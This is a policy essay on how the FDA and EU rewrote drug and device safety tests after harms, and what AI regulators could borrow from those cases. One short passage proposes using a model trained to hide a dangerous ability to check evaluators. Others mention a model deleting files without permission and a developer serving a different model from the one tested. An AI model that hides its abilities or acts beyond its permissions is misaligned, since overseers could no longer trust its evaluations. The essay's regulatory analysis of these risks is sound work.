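About 45 events would be enough to meet the 1.8 limit if they split evenly between the drug and control groups, but a company can't count on an even split. By the same approximation, a drug with no effect on the heart has a 90 percent chance of meeting the 1.8 limit with 122 events and the 1.3 limit with 611. The maker of semaglutide planned a trial before approval that would continue until at least 122 events had occurred.

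Suppose instead that a drug really raises the risk by 43 percent, the estimate for rosiglitazone. It would have about a one in four chance of meeting the first limit with 122 events, and less than a one in 1,000 chance of meeting the second with 611. The first stage therefore allowed some dangerous drugs to be sold for a few years so that companies did not all have to finish a very large trial before selling a drug.

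### What the new trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed heart trials of eight drugs under the guidance. None of the trials found an excess of the heart attacks, strokes and deaths they were designed to detect. The trials also provided much more evidence than the original drug applications. The application for saxagliptin contained 40 heart events, while the later trial recorded 1,222. The count went from 38 to 1,302 for liraglutide and from 18 to 621 for alogliptin.

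Saxagliptin shows why larger trials mattered. In eight early trials, 22 of the 3,356 patients taking it had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 18 of the 1,251 patients not taking it. *Saxagliptin for the treatment of type 2 diabetes mellitus* (Cobble and Frederich, 2012) reports a risk ratio of 0.43 (interval 0.23 to 0.80). Frederich worked for Bristol-Myers Squibb, a maker of the drug, but the paper presented a benefit to the heart only as a hypothesis for a larger trial to test. In that trial, which enrolled 16,492 patients, the apparent benefit disappeared, with 613 events on saxagliptin and 609 on placebo, a ratio of 1.00 (interval 0.89 to 1.12).

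In the same trial, 289 patients on saxagliptin went to hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo (hazard ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.51). Saxagliptin still met both limits because heart failure was not part of the trial's main endpoint. The drug had been on sale for four years when the results appeared in 2013. Trials of another drug, canagliflozin, found more amputations, a harm the guidance hadn't mentioned.

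The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 guarded against a repeat of the harm people suspected from rosiglitazone. The trials also revealed other harms, because companies followed thousands of sick patients for years and recorded whatever happened to them. If the FDA had found a quicker way to check for heart attacks alone, it might have missed the heart failure and the amputations.

The guidance also left companies considerable freedom in designing their trials, which made the results hard to compare. A trial of alogliptin, a drug of the same type as saxagliptin, was shorter than the saxagliptin trial and found a similar increase in heart failure, but the increase was not statistically significant. The FDA could not tell whether the differences between trials came from the drugs, the designs or chance.

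Tests meant to detect harm from diabetes drugs also showed that some of the drugs protect the heart, which changed how doctors choose treatments. In a 2015 trial of empagliflozin, patients taking the drug had fewer deaths from heart disease. In December 2016, the FDA approved it to reduce such deaths in people with type 2 diabetes and heart disease, the first approval of its kind for a diabetes drug. *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) describes this and the trials that followed.

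Rosiglitazone later came to look less dangerous. The FDA restricted it in 2010, then asked independent researchers to re-examine the results of the RECORD trial, which had followed 4,447 patients for an average of 5.5 years. Nasrallah and colleagues report 68 heart attacks with rosiglitazone and 60 with the older drugs. The FDA lifted its restrictions on prescribing in 2013 and ended the remaining special safety programme in 2015.

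Turner argues that the FDA has since considered the 2007 meta-analysis misleading. He isn't neutral, because he told the FDA's advisers in 2007 that the analysis deserved no weight. RECORD doesn't prove that rosiglitazone is harmless. Its patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, 18 percent of patients dropped out, and those 128 heart attacks give an interval from roughly 0.8 to 1.6. The FDA may therefore have rewritten its test because of a danger that didn't exist, but it was right that the old trials could not have detected one.

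### Withdrawing the limits

In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug still needed a heart trial. They voted to continue the trials in an improved form, according to *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit*. The FDA's own account instead emphasises that members wanted the agency to order studies after approval in response to warning signs, rather than apply a single rule to all drugs.

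The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020, a little over 11 years after issuing it. In the Federal Register notice, the agency explained that none of the trials had found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. It seems to have concluded that the trials had answered the safety question. The notice uses the word "outdated" for a separate draft from February 2008, although Turner quotes it as describing this guidance.

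The replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), has no limit on the risk ratio. It recommends minimum numbers of patients in the trials before approval:

| Patients taking the new drug | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure in late-stage trials | 4,000 patient-years |
| For at least one year | 1,500 |
| For at least two years | 500 |
| With moderate or severe chronic kidney disease | 500 |
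| With heart or circulatory disease | 600 |
| Over 65 | 600 |

One patient can count towards several of these groups, but at least 1,200 patients should belong to one or more of the last three. The FDA's general guidance from 2005 recommends 100 patients for a year, and the draft recommends 15 times as many. If none of the 500 patients in a trial suffers a particular harm within two years, the 3/*n* rule puts the two-year rate of that harm below 0.6 percent.

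The draft is better than the old limits at finding unexpected harms in kidney patients or older people, but much worse at measuring a moderate rise in heart attacks. In saxagliptin's early trials, patients taking the drug had about 6 heart events per 1,000 patient-years. At that rate, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 25 events. The older and sicker patients the draft calls for would have more, but probably still far fewer than the 611 events a company would want before trying to rule out a 30 percent increase.

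This relies heavily on warning signs in small amounts of data, and saxagliptin's first 40 events were misleading. The FDA can still ask for a larger number of events if it has a particular concern, and it expects to discuss this with the company before late-stage trials begin. But the eight drugs that reassured the FDA were of three types, and a drug that works in a new way could affect the heart differently.

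The FDA has been slow to finish the replacement guidance. In May 2026, more than six years after publication, the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020) was still labeled "Draft" on the agency's website, with a note that it was not for implementation. Companies therefore have a good idea of what the FDA wants, but no final guidance.

Some companies still run large heart trials. HealthDay's *EASD* (2026) reports a trial of orforglipron, Eli Lilly's daily pill, in 2,749 people. The risk ratio compared with insulin was 0.84, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.20, and the upper end of that interval is below the old limit of 1.3. A trial of Lilly's tirzepatide enrolled more than 13,000 people, and the FDA approved the drug for lowering heart risk in August 2026, according to Eli Lilly's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026). Companies now have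 a commercial reason to pay for such trials, since a proven heart benefit helps sell the drug, but that reason is weakest when a company suspects its drug does harm.

### The heart-rhythm test after terfenadine

Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug. The liver normally breaks it down before much of it reaches the heart. But some common medicines, including the antifungal ketoconazole, block this process, and terfenadine can then build up and dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm. Doctors had reported such cases by 1990, and the drug left the American market in 1998.

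The new test came in 2005 in E14, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies write shared guidance. The test measures the *QT interval*, the time on a heart tracing from the start of each electrical contraction signal to the heart's recovery. Drugs that lengthen this interval can trigger the rhythm disturbance. A company gives the drug to volunteers and compares their tracings with those of people on placebo. The result is negative if the upper end of the confidence interval for the average lengthening is below 10 milliseconds. Regulators can still approve a drug that exceeds the limit, but its maker has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials.

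E14 also includes a check on the test itself. Some volunteers take a drug already known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. If the researchers can't detect that drug's effect, a negative result for the new drug means little.

AI testers could use a similar check when they claim that a new model lacks a dangerous ability. They could first test a model that is known to have the ability but has been trained to hide it. If they fail to find the ability there, regulators should put little trust in their negative result for the new model. The check would expose weak testers, but passing it would not prove that they had found everything the new model can do.

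Regulators relaxed the procedure in December 2015 but kept the 10-millisecond limit. A company can now often use heart tracings from its early trials, in which volunteers take increasing doses, to calculate how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. This can make a separate study unnecessary. Regulators could make this change in guidance because the hazard and the limit stayed the same.

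The QT interval is another surrogate, and an imperfect one, because some drugs lengthen it but rarely cause the rhythm disturbance. A QT study also covers only one kind of heart risk. It would not have revealed the harm from rofecoxib, which affected the heart in a different way and was withdrawn a few months before regulators adopted E14.

### Rofecoxib and the power to order studies

The FDA approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In 2000, a trial in about 8,000 people with arthritis found that patients taking it had heart attacks at least four times as often as patients taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that was true.

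The FDA had little power to make Merck settle the question of rofecoxib's heart risks. With some exceptions, it could request but not order studies of a drug already on sale. It also had to negotiate label changes, and the new warning about heart risks did not appear until April 2002. Another trial, meant to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the drug as with placebo, and Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

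In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order studies and label changes after approval when it has evidence of a serious risk. The same law led to Sentinel, a system that searches health records. Congress did not specify an endpoint or a pass mark, so the FDA could write a new test for each harm that emerged.

The FDA used this power in its diabetes guidance 15 months later. The guidance was only a recommendation, but it said that the further trial to meet the limit of 1.3 would be required under the 2007 law. Before approval, a company could argue with the FDA about the best way to study heart risks, but after approval it would be legally required to run the trial.

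An order doesn't guarantee a prompt study. Carpenter and Ezell mention drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, after Congress had passed the law. Five years later, the drugs' makers had not finished most of the studies they had promised. The diabetes trials fared better, perhaps partly because companies hoped to find a benefit. The makers of saxagliptin, for example, ran a trial large enough to look for one.

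### How long the corrections took

| Drug | First signal | New requirement | Time between them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Late 1961 | October 1962 | Under 1 year | Law |
| Terfenadine | By 1990 | 2005 | About 15 years | Guidance |
| Rofecoxib | 2000 | September 2007 | About 7 years | Law |
| Rosiglitazone | 2000, or May 2007 | December 2008 | 8 years, or 19 months | Guidance |

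For diabetes drugs as a group, the delay was 38 years, counting from the tolbutamide trial. The FDA acted fairly quickly once a widely used drug was in the headlines, and very slowly before that. Changing the law can be faster than writing guidance. Congress acted within a year after thalidomide, while regulators took about 15 years to agree on a guideline after terfenadine. But guidance is easier to correct later. The FDA withdrew the diabetes limits with a notice, whereas the requirement to prove that drugs work has been in the law since 1962.

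Even 19 months would be too slow for most AI tests. An AI regulator could save time if it already had the power to order a study when it needed one, as the FDA did by 2008. It could also adapt the two limits. After ruling out a large increase in some harm, a developer could release a new model from its own servers to a random half of its customers while the rest kept the old one. The regulator would require the developer to count, for example, how often each model deleted files without permission, and would allow a general release once the upper end of the interval fell below the second limit.

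If a failure occurred once in 10,000 tasks, observing 611 failures would take about 6 million tasks, which a popular model might complete in a day. Clustered failures would make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow, so the study would have to run longer and cover different conditions. The method suits only harms that a regulator can accept hundreds of times during the study.

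## How device regulators rewrote their tests after harm

Every new drug must be tested in patients. Makers get most new medical devices that the FDA reviews to market by showing that they resemble an older device. This is quicker and cheaper, but it lets a fault in an old test pass from one product to the next. AI developers also release variations on earlier models, so a regulator might be tempted to treat them the same way.

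### Device classes and the equivalence route

In 1976, Congress passed a law that gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) explains the three classes that the law created. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, only have to follow general rules, such as those on labelling and manufacturing. Class II devices also have to meet *special controls*, requirements such as a performance test, a warning or a patient registry that the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, need premarket approval based on scientific evidence.

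Special controls allow officials to require a particular test for a particular hazard, but only if they know enough to write the test. In 2001, a panel of outside experts advised the FDA to keep metal-on-metal hips in class III because there was too little information to write special controls for them.

The quicker route is the *510(k)*, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no new kind of safety question. The predicate may itself have reached the market through comparison with an older device, and the chain can go back to a product that was sold before the 1976 law and that the FDA may never have reviewed.

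Suppose the maker of an artificial hip tests it on a machine that presses the ball squarely into the socket. A second maker runs the same test, gets the same result and receives clearance. If surgeons sometimes fit the socket at an angle, so that the ball grinds against the socket's rim, neither test will reveal the danger. The matching results may even make officials more confident in both hips.

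A predicate can also have a known fault. The law excludes devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found in violation, but not those that their makers have recalled voluntarily. In 1999, Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen, a mesh sling for incontinence, but a sling that had entered the market by comparison with it stayed on sale.

The FDA has struggled to tighten this route. In 2018 its officials discussed retiring older predicates, but they dropped the idea after public comments, MedTech Dive reports. In 2023 the agency instead published draft advice on choosing a good predicate, such as one whose maker had used well-established test methods. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the advice as "under construction", and the device maker Abbott has asked the agency to withdraw it, according to RAPS (2025).

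### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip, a metal ball turns in a metal socket. As the surfaces rub together, they shed cobalt and chromium, which can damage the surrounding tissue. These hips belonged to class III, the highest-risk class, but the 1976 law let makers sell older types of class III devices, and new ones equivalent to them, without premarket approval until the FDA ordered it for that type. The FDA issued the order for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, so the equivalence route stayed open to them for 40 years.

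In August 2010, DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, recalled its ASR hip implants. The joint registry for England and Wales had found that about one in eight patients with the total-hip version needed another operation within five years. In May 2011, the FDA ordered all five American manufacturers to study their implants. In January 2013 it proposed requiring approval for them, and it finalized the requirement in February 2016.

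Testers already knew that hip implants wear out, but the studies showed that their procedure for testing wear had been too gentle. According to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*, the makers supplied results from more than 2,000 failed implants. On average, the parts had worn more than the laboratory tests submitted before clearance had predicted. Pressure on the rim of the socket was one of the factors associated with heavier wear. The FDA has since helped develop tests that simulate more extreme loads.

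One commenter asked the FDA to set a standard for the amount of metal in patients' blood. The agency declined, saying that laboratories got different results from one another and that nobody had established how metal levels related to patients' health. The studies supported its caution, since some patients above a commonly used threshold of 7 micrograms per litre had no symptoms and some below it suffered harm. The FDA could still demand evidence of safety from each maker, even though it could not name a safe blood level.

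The order applied to models already on sale. Makers had to apply for approval by 18 May 2016 or stop selling their hips, and those that applied in time could keep selling during the review. The FDA now lists no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the American market, although it has approved two devices for hip resurfacing, a different operation.

The new requirement could do little for people who already had the implants. A hospital can return an unused hip, but removing one from a patient takes major surgery, and the decision depends on how that patient is faring. Some commenters asked for a trust fund to pay for failed hips, but the FDA said this was outside the scope of its order. DePuy offered to cover the costs of monitoring and replacing ASR hips, and in 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle roughly 8,000 claims.

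A stricter test can also make it harder for patients to win compensation. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that federal law did not block a patient's claims of faulty design over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. In 2008 it held that premarket approval, the stricter route, did block state-law claims that would add to the federal requirements. A legislature that creates an approval system for AI models would therefore have to decide whether approval protects developers from lawsuits. If it does, people harmed by a model that wrongly passed might get no compensation, and developers would have one less reason to hold back a model they suspect is dangerous.

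### Vaginal mesh

Surgeons used synthetic mesh to support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place, a condition called prolapse. Makers won clearance by comparing it with earlier surgical mesh used for other repairs, such as hernias. In the vagina, the mesh could wear through surrounding tissue and cause lasting pain. Comparing the material alone would not show how it behaved in another part of the body.

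In January 2012, after warnings to surgeons in 2008 and 2011, the FDA ordered more than 30 makers of prolapse mesh to study their products. On 1 May 2014, it proposed requiring premarket approval for the mesh. Before making such a change, the FDA must by law issue a proposed order, convene an expert panel and review public comments (Federal Register, 2016). It issued the final order in January 2016, and makers had until July 2018 to apply for approval.

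Under the equivalence route, a mesh had to be about as good as an earlier mesh, so it could pass even if neither left patients better off. The new test compared mesh with surgery that didn't use it. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA orders manufacturers of surgical pelvic mesh to stop selling all devices* (2019) quotes Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, explaining that the agency wanted evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it.

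The last two makers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, could not provide that evidence, and on 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered them to stop selling their three remaining products. Three-year results later showed similar outcomes with and without mesh, but the FDA kept its position because mesh carries extra risks, such as wearing through tissue.

The makers had to pay for the new studies, and most chose to stop selling prolapse mesh instead. That protected future patients from products with poor evidence. But many of the studies never took place, so women who already had the mesh learned less about their own risks. *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh* (Brennan, 2019) reports that thousands of patients had sued by then. To get the evidence as well as the withdrawal, a regulator would have to make companies finish their studies even after they leave the market.

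Supply was less of a problem because surgeons could still repair prolapse with the patient's own tissue. The order didn't cover mesh for stress incontinence or mesh that surgeons insert through the abdomen, as the American obstetricians' college, ACOG (2025), points out.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light. Oximeters compare two colours of light to cancel out this effect, but the correction appears insufficient, according to FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024).

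In 2005, a laboratory study linked darker skin to pulse oximeter errors at low oxygen levels. The FDA's 2013 guidance nevertheless asked makers to test only about ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. In December 2020, researchers reported comparing hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. The readings were all between 92 and 96 percent, which looks fairly safe. At a Michigan hospital, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. In a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

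The main pass mark could hide this difference. It limits a kind of average error, which testers calculate by squaring each error, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose an oximeter reads 1 percentage point too high for eight light-skinned people and 4 points too high for two dark-skinned people:

*√((8 × 1² + 2 × 4²) ÷ 10) = 2 points*

The device easily meets a 3-point limit, although its readings are seriously wrong for everyone in the smaller group. China's 90 percent pass mark for AI answers has the same weakness, since a model can answer every question on one subject wrong and still pass.

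Reports of harm did little to expose the problem. The FDA counted 12,248 adverse event reports on oximeters from January 2000 to October 2023, and only 101 concerned inaccurate readings. A nurse who sees 94 percent on the screen has no reason to suspect that the true figure is 87 unless an arterial blood test shows it.

The FDA published a new draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, in January 2025. The table compares it with the 2013 guidance as MedTech Dive and the Star Tribune describe that guidance.

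| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| People with dark skin | At least 2, or 15 percent | At least 25 percent in the darkest of three groups |
| Largest difference in average error between skin-tone groups | No limit | Under 3.5 points at oxygen levels of 70 to 85 percent, and under 1.5 points above that |

The draft keeps an overall limit of 3 points but no longer relies on it alone. The invented oximeter would fail at the higher oxygen levels because its average errors differ by 3 points between the two groups. Makers would also have to show with 95 percent confidence that the true difference is below the limit, which is one reason the draft calls for testing many more people. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders* that some manufacturers and other commenters asked the FDA to justify the larger number of participants and to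 follow a forthcoming international standard more closely.

The new test is voluntary for oximeters already on the market. The draft recommends that makers collect data on skin tone and submit it in a new 510(k). In return, the FDA generally intends to review the data within 30 days if the device hasn't changed significantly, and to list on its website the oximeters that pass. Makers would pay for the testing, and those that expect a bad result have the least reason to do it. An order to retest or leave the market would have applied to every maker, but it could have left hospitals short of a device they use constantly.

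The draft was still not final in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was a second-tier priority for the coming year. By then, more than 21 years had passed since the laboratory study and almost six since the hospital study.

Some companies didn't wait for the final guidance. Philips (2026) announced in July that its sensor had been cleared. The company said the sensor's accuracy differed by less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin at oxygen levels of 85 to 100 percent. A draft can therefore influence a company that wants to advertise a good result. But oximeters sold directly to consumers as "wellness" products generally escape FDA review. In January 2026, the agency issued guidance that may put more wearable devices in that category, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final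 Guidance Documents*.

### Breast implants and Europe's deadlines

In Europe, private companies called *notified bodies* check higher-risk devices before sale, and the manufacturers pay them. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified the breast implants of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It knew in advance when the auditors would visit and hid this from them. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received the implants.

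A harder test of the approved silicone would not have helped, because PIP was selling a different one. An AI regulator would face the same problem if a developer submitted one version of a model for testing and served another to customers. The regulator could guard against this by sending unannounced test questions through the public service and comparing the answers with those of the approved version.

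The European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made them compulsory at least once every five years and required stronger clinical evidence and closer supervision of notified bodies. Unlike the American oximeter draft, it required manufacturers to get new certificates to keep selling existing devices.

There weren't enough notified bodies to do the work. Legislators had planned to apply the regulation from May 2020 but postponed it by a year during the pandemic. Many devices with old certificates could stay on sale until May 2024. In 2023, legislators feared that hospitals would run short of devices and extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, provided that makers had begun seeking new certificates. Some products may therefore still be on sale under the old rules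 more than 18 years after the discovery of the fraud.

The EU chose to apply its new rules most broadly and then had to delay doing so, while the FDA kept its oximeter test voluntary for existing products. An AI regulator would have far fewer products to recheck, since only a few companies make frontier models, but it would have few people able to check them. It would do better to start with the most hazardous models than to set one deadline for everything.

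### Substantial equivalence for AI models

A regulator could let a developer skip part of the testing for a model that closely resembles an earlier one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lets a developer skip an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm.

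The Code also lets a developer use as its reference a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about that model and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This resembles how the United States treats devices sold before 1976. People have used these older models, but that doesn't mean anyone has tested them well.

Such a rule is useful for small updates. If a developer changes a model's tone or corrects its Welsh, repeating an eight-week laboratory trial would waste testers' time. But the rule should exclude most new frontier models, because developers build them to do more than their predecessors. OpenAI's Astra, for example, was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploiting recent software flaws. A difference that large raises new safety questions even if both models have the same architecture and stated purpose.

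Small changes are also harder to identify in a language model than in an oximeter. Under the oximeter draft, a maker may not need new clinical tests if it leaves the light path, signal processing and algorithm alone. A language model has no such separate parts, and retraining it for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. But automated tests are easy to rerun, so a developer claiming equivalence could repeat all of them and omit only the slow tests.

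Standards can slip gradually even when each comparison is honest. If each model may give up to 10 percent more harmful answers than the one before, the tenth successor could give 2.6 times as many as the original. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every model with one fixed reference. They could also ask how much harm would happen without the product, as the FDA eventually did with mesh.

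One advantage of equivalence is that, if regulators kept good records, they could identify every later model that had relied on a faulty model's test results and require its developer to test again. For models that run on the developer's own servers, they could set a deadline like the 90 days in the hip order. To avoid cutting off hospitals or businesses that depend on the service, the developer could keep an older version ready, as long as it passes the new test. Downloaded copies, like the hips already in patients, would be outside the rule.

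## Approving future changes in advance

A maker that relies on comparison with an older product still has to apply again for each significant change. For software, which a company may want to update several times a year, a regulator can also approve changes in advance. The FDA does this through a *predetermined change control plan*, which it authorises together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again.

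### Why updates are a problem

Suppose a hospital uses a program that looks for tumours in scans. A year after the FDA cleared it, the maker has twice as many scans to train it on. Retraining would probably make the program more accurate overall, but it could make it worse for some patients, and the FDA based its decision on tests of the old version. Normally, a maker has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) that AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had spent a median of 162 days in review. In the meantime, hospitals keep using the less accurate version, and the maker may decide that a small improvement isn't worth an application.

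The FDA first suggested the plans in 2019. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt during use.

Congress wrote the plans into the U.S. Code in December 2022. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker can't sell an unfinished product and promise to fix it later. The agency can require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended. Another maker seeking clearance by comparison must compare its device with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, devices could be cleared by comparison with updates that no official had reviewed.

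FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, as *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends including only a few, each specific enough to test. A maker might plan to retrain the software for better accuracy, make it work with images from new brands of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients the device already covers. The description should also state how often the maker expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether updates will install automatically.

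The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect new data, retrain the software, test it and install the update. Testers compare the new version with both the original and the version it would replace, using data that the developers haven't seen. If the update misses its pass mark, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is fair when the test was faulty, but the maker itself judges what caused the failure.

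In the *impact assessment*, the maker evaluates the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and the combined effect of making them all. For example, two updates that are harmless alone could cause errors together.

Unlike the guidance, an authorised plan binds the maker. If the maker departs from the plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

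A maker will usually need a new application if it:

- gives the device a new use, for example by offering patients a skin-lesion program designed for doctors
- adds an ability that isn't in the plan
- makes a planned change but doesn't follow the protocol
- changes the plan itself.

### An X-ray reader and new machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it for additional X-ray machines. The FDA gives no figures, so the ones in this plan are invented:

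| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the program to read images from additional X-ray machines |
| Fixed test set | 400 unseen X-rays with misplaced tubes, half from the old machines and half from the new ones, and 400 with correctly placed tubes |
| Accuracy floor | For each type of machine, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of misplaced tubes found must be above 85 percent |
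| Limit on false alarms | No more than the original version |
| Withdrawal | Restore the previous version if the program misses more than 15 of any batch of 100 misplaced tubes during use |

Suppose the retrained program finds 182 of the 200 misplaced tubes, or 91 percent, on images from the new machines. The interval runs from about 86 to 94 percent, so the program passes. If it found 176, or 88 percent, the interval would start at about 83 percent and the program would fail, even though the best estimate is above the floor. The limit on false alarms stops the program from passing by flagging every image.

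The withdrawal rule can also give the wrong result. If the program still finds 91 percent of misplaced tubes, the rule will wrongly trigger a withdrawal after about 2 percent of batches. If the program finds only 75 percent, the rule will correctly trigger one after about 99 percent of batches. The rule works because radiologists read every X-ray anyway, including those the program didn't flag, and can count the tubes it missed. Without those readings, the maker wouldn't know what share the program finds.

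A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each run teaches the maker a little about which images the program gets wrong, and the maker may start to design updates around them. The FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also asks whether they have a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

### A real update

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The original version uses only the scan. The update also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the original version if these are missing. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

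| | Floor | Original | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 30 percent | 41.0 percent | 44.6 percent |
| Patients without it whom the program correctly ruled out | 80 percent | 86.6 percent | 88.0 percent |

The update passed, but it found only three more patients than the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The plan also required the maker to show that the update was less than 10 percentage points worse than the original on each measure. That margin alone would probably have allowed an update that found three fewer patients. The floor was stricter because the maker had to show with statistical confidence that the program found more than 30 percent of the patients, which takes about 33 of the 83.

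The update didn't fix a weakness that doesn't show up in the averages. Both versions found only 11.8 percent of patients who had the disease but whose lungs still worked fairly well. The scans came from records that hospitals and researchers collected between 2005 and 2018, and 86 percent of the patients were White. Reusing a fixed set of scans is a good way to check that an update hasn't made a program worse, but it can't show how well the program works on today's patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues developed Fibresolve, so this was not an independent test.

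### AI devices after clearance

The FDA had authorised 692 AI devices by 2023 and added 168 in 2024, according to Almarie and colleagues. Only 28 of those 168, or 17 percent, had a change control plan, and more than half of the 28 were for radiology. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

The public often can't tell how well these devices worked to begin with. Of the 168 public summaries, only 49 gave both the share of sick patients a device identified and the share of healthy ones it ruled out, and only 26 reported the patients' race or ethnicity. Almarie and colleagues also cite a review of the 692 earlier devices, which found that fewer than 2 percent linked to a peer-reviewed study of their performance. A maker may have done tests that the summary leaves out, but doctors who don't know a device's original accuracy will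 have trouble noticing that an update has reduced it.

A device can also get worse without any update. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating older patients, its images may no longer resemble the ones in the tests, a problem known as *data drift*. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect this. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA expects makers to monitor their devices as they update them and to explain how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, which its ordinary reporting system would probably miss.

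The FDA can order a maker to collect data on a device already on sale, but it has acknowledged that this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Coleman and Pencina (2025) report this in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, and propose a voluntary scheme. It would cover only devices that can give different answers to the same input and pose a medium or high risk to patients. Devices that keep learning from new data would retake the maker's original test at intervals that would lengthen if the results stayed acceptable. For devices with unpredictability built into their programming, hospitals would record errors during use and pool the totals in a shared registry without exchanging patients' records.

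This would be cheap, since makers already have the test data and hospitals already keep electronic records. But it would miss a systematic error, like the one pulse oximeters make on dark skin, if the AI device always gave the same answer to the same input. Retaking the original test also can't detect a change in a hospital's patients, although Coleman and Pencina would allow extra tests with the hospital's own data.

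They expect makers to join because undetected failures could lead to lawsuits and damage their reputations. But a maker that already suspects a fault may prefer not to collect the evidence. The FDA could partly solve this problem by authorising a change control plan only if the maker agrees to monitor the updated device.

### Whether the idea works for general-purpose models

A plan for approving changes in advance works for software that reads X-rays because the software has a narrow purpose, its maker can list the likely changes, and a misplaced tube will look much the same on an X-ray in ten years. None of these three conditions holds for frontier models.

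The law requires planned changes to keep a device within its intended use. That rules out most changes to an X-ray reader. But if a developer described a frontier model's intended use as answering questions and carrying out tasks on a computer, almost any change would be allowed, including one that made the model much better at breaking into networks.

Changes to a frontier model are also hard to list in advance. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains a program that detects when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The new version can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new application to offer this ability, because the plan includes no method for testing it. Frontier models often gain abilities that nobody predicted, so nearly every major update would need a new application under the FDA's rule, and the plan would save little time.

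The tests also do not stay useful for long, as SWE-bench Verified showed. A developer could meet the conditions of a two-year-old plan with a test that no longer measures anything useful.

### Agreed triggers for retesting

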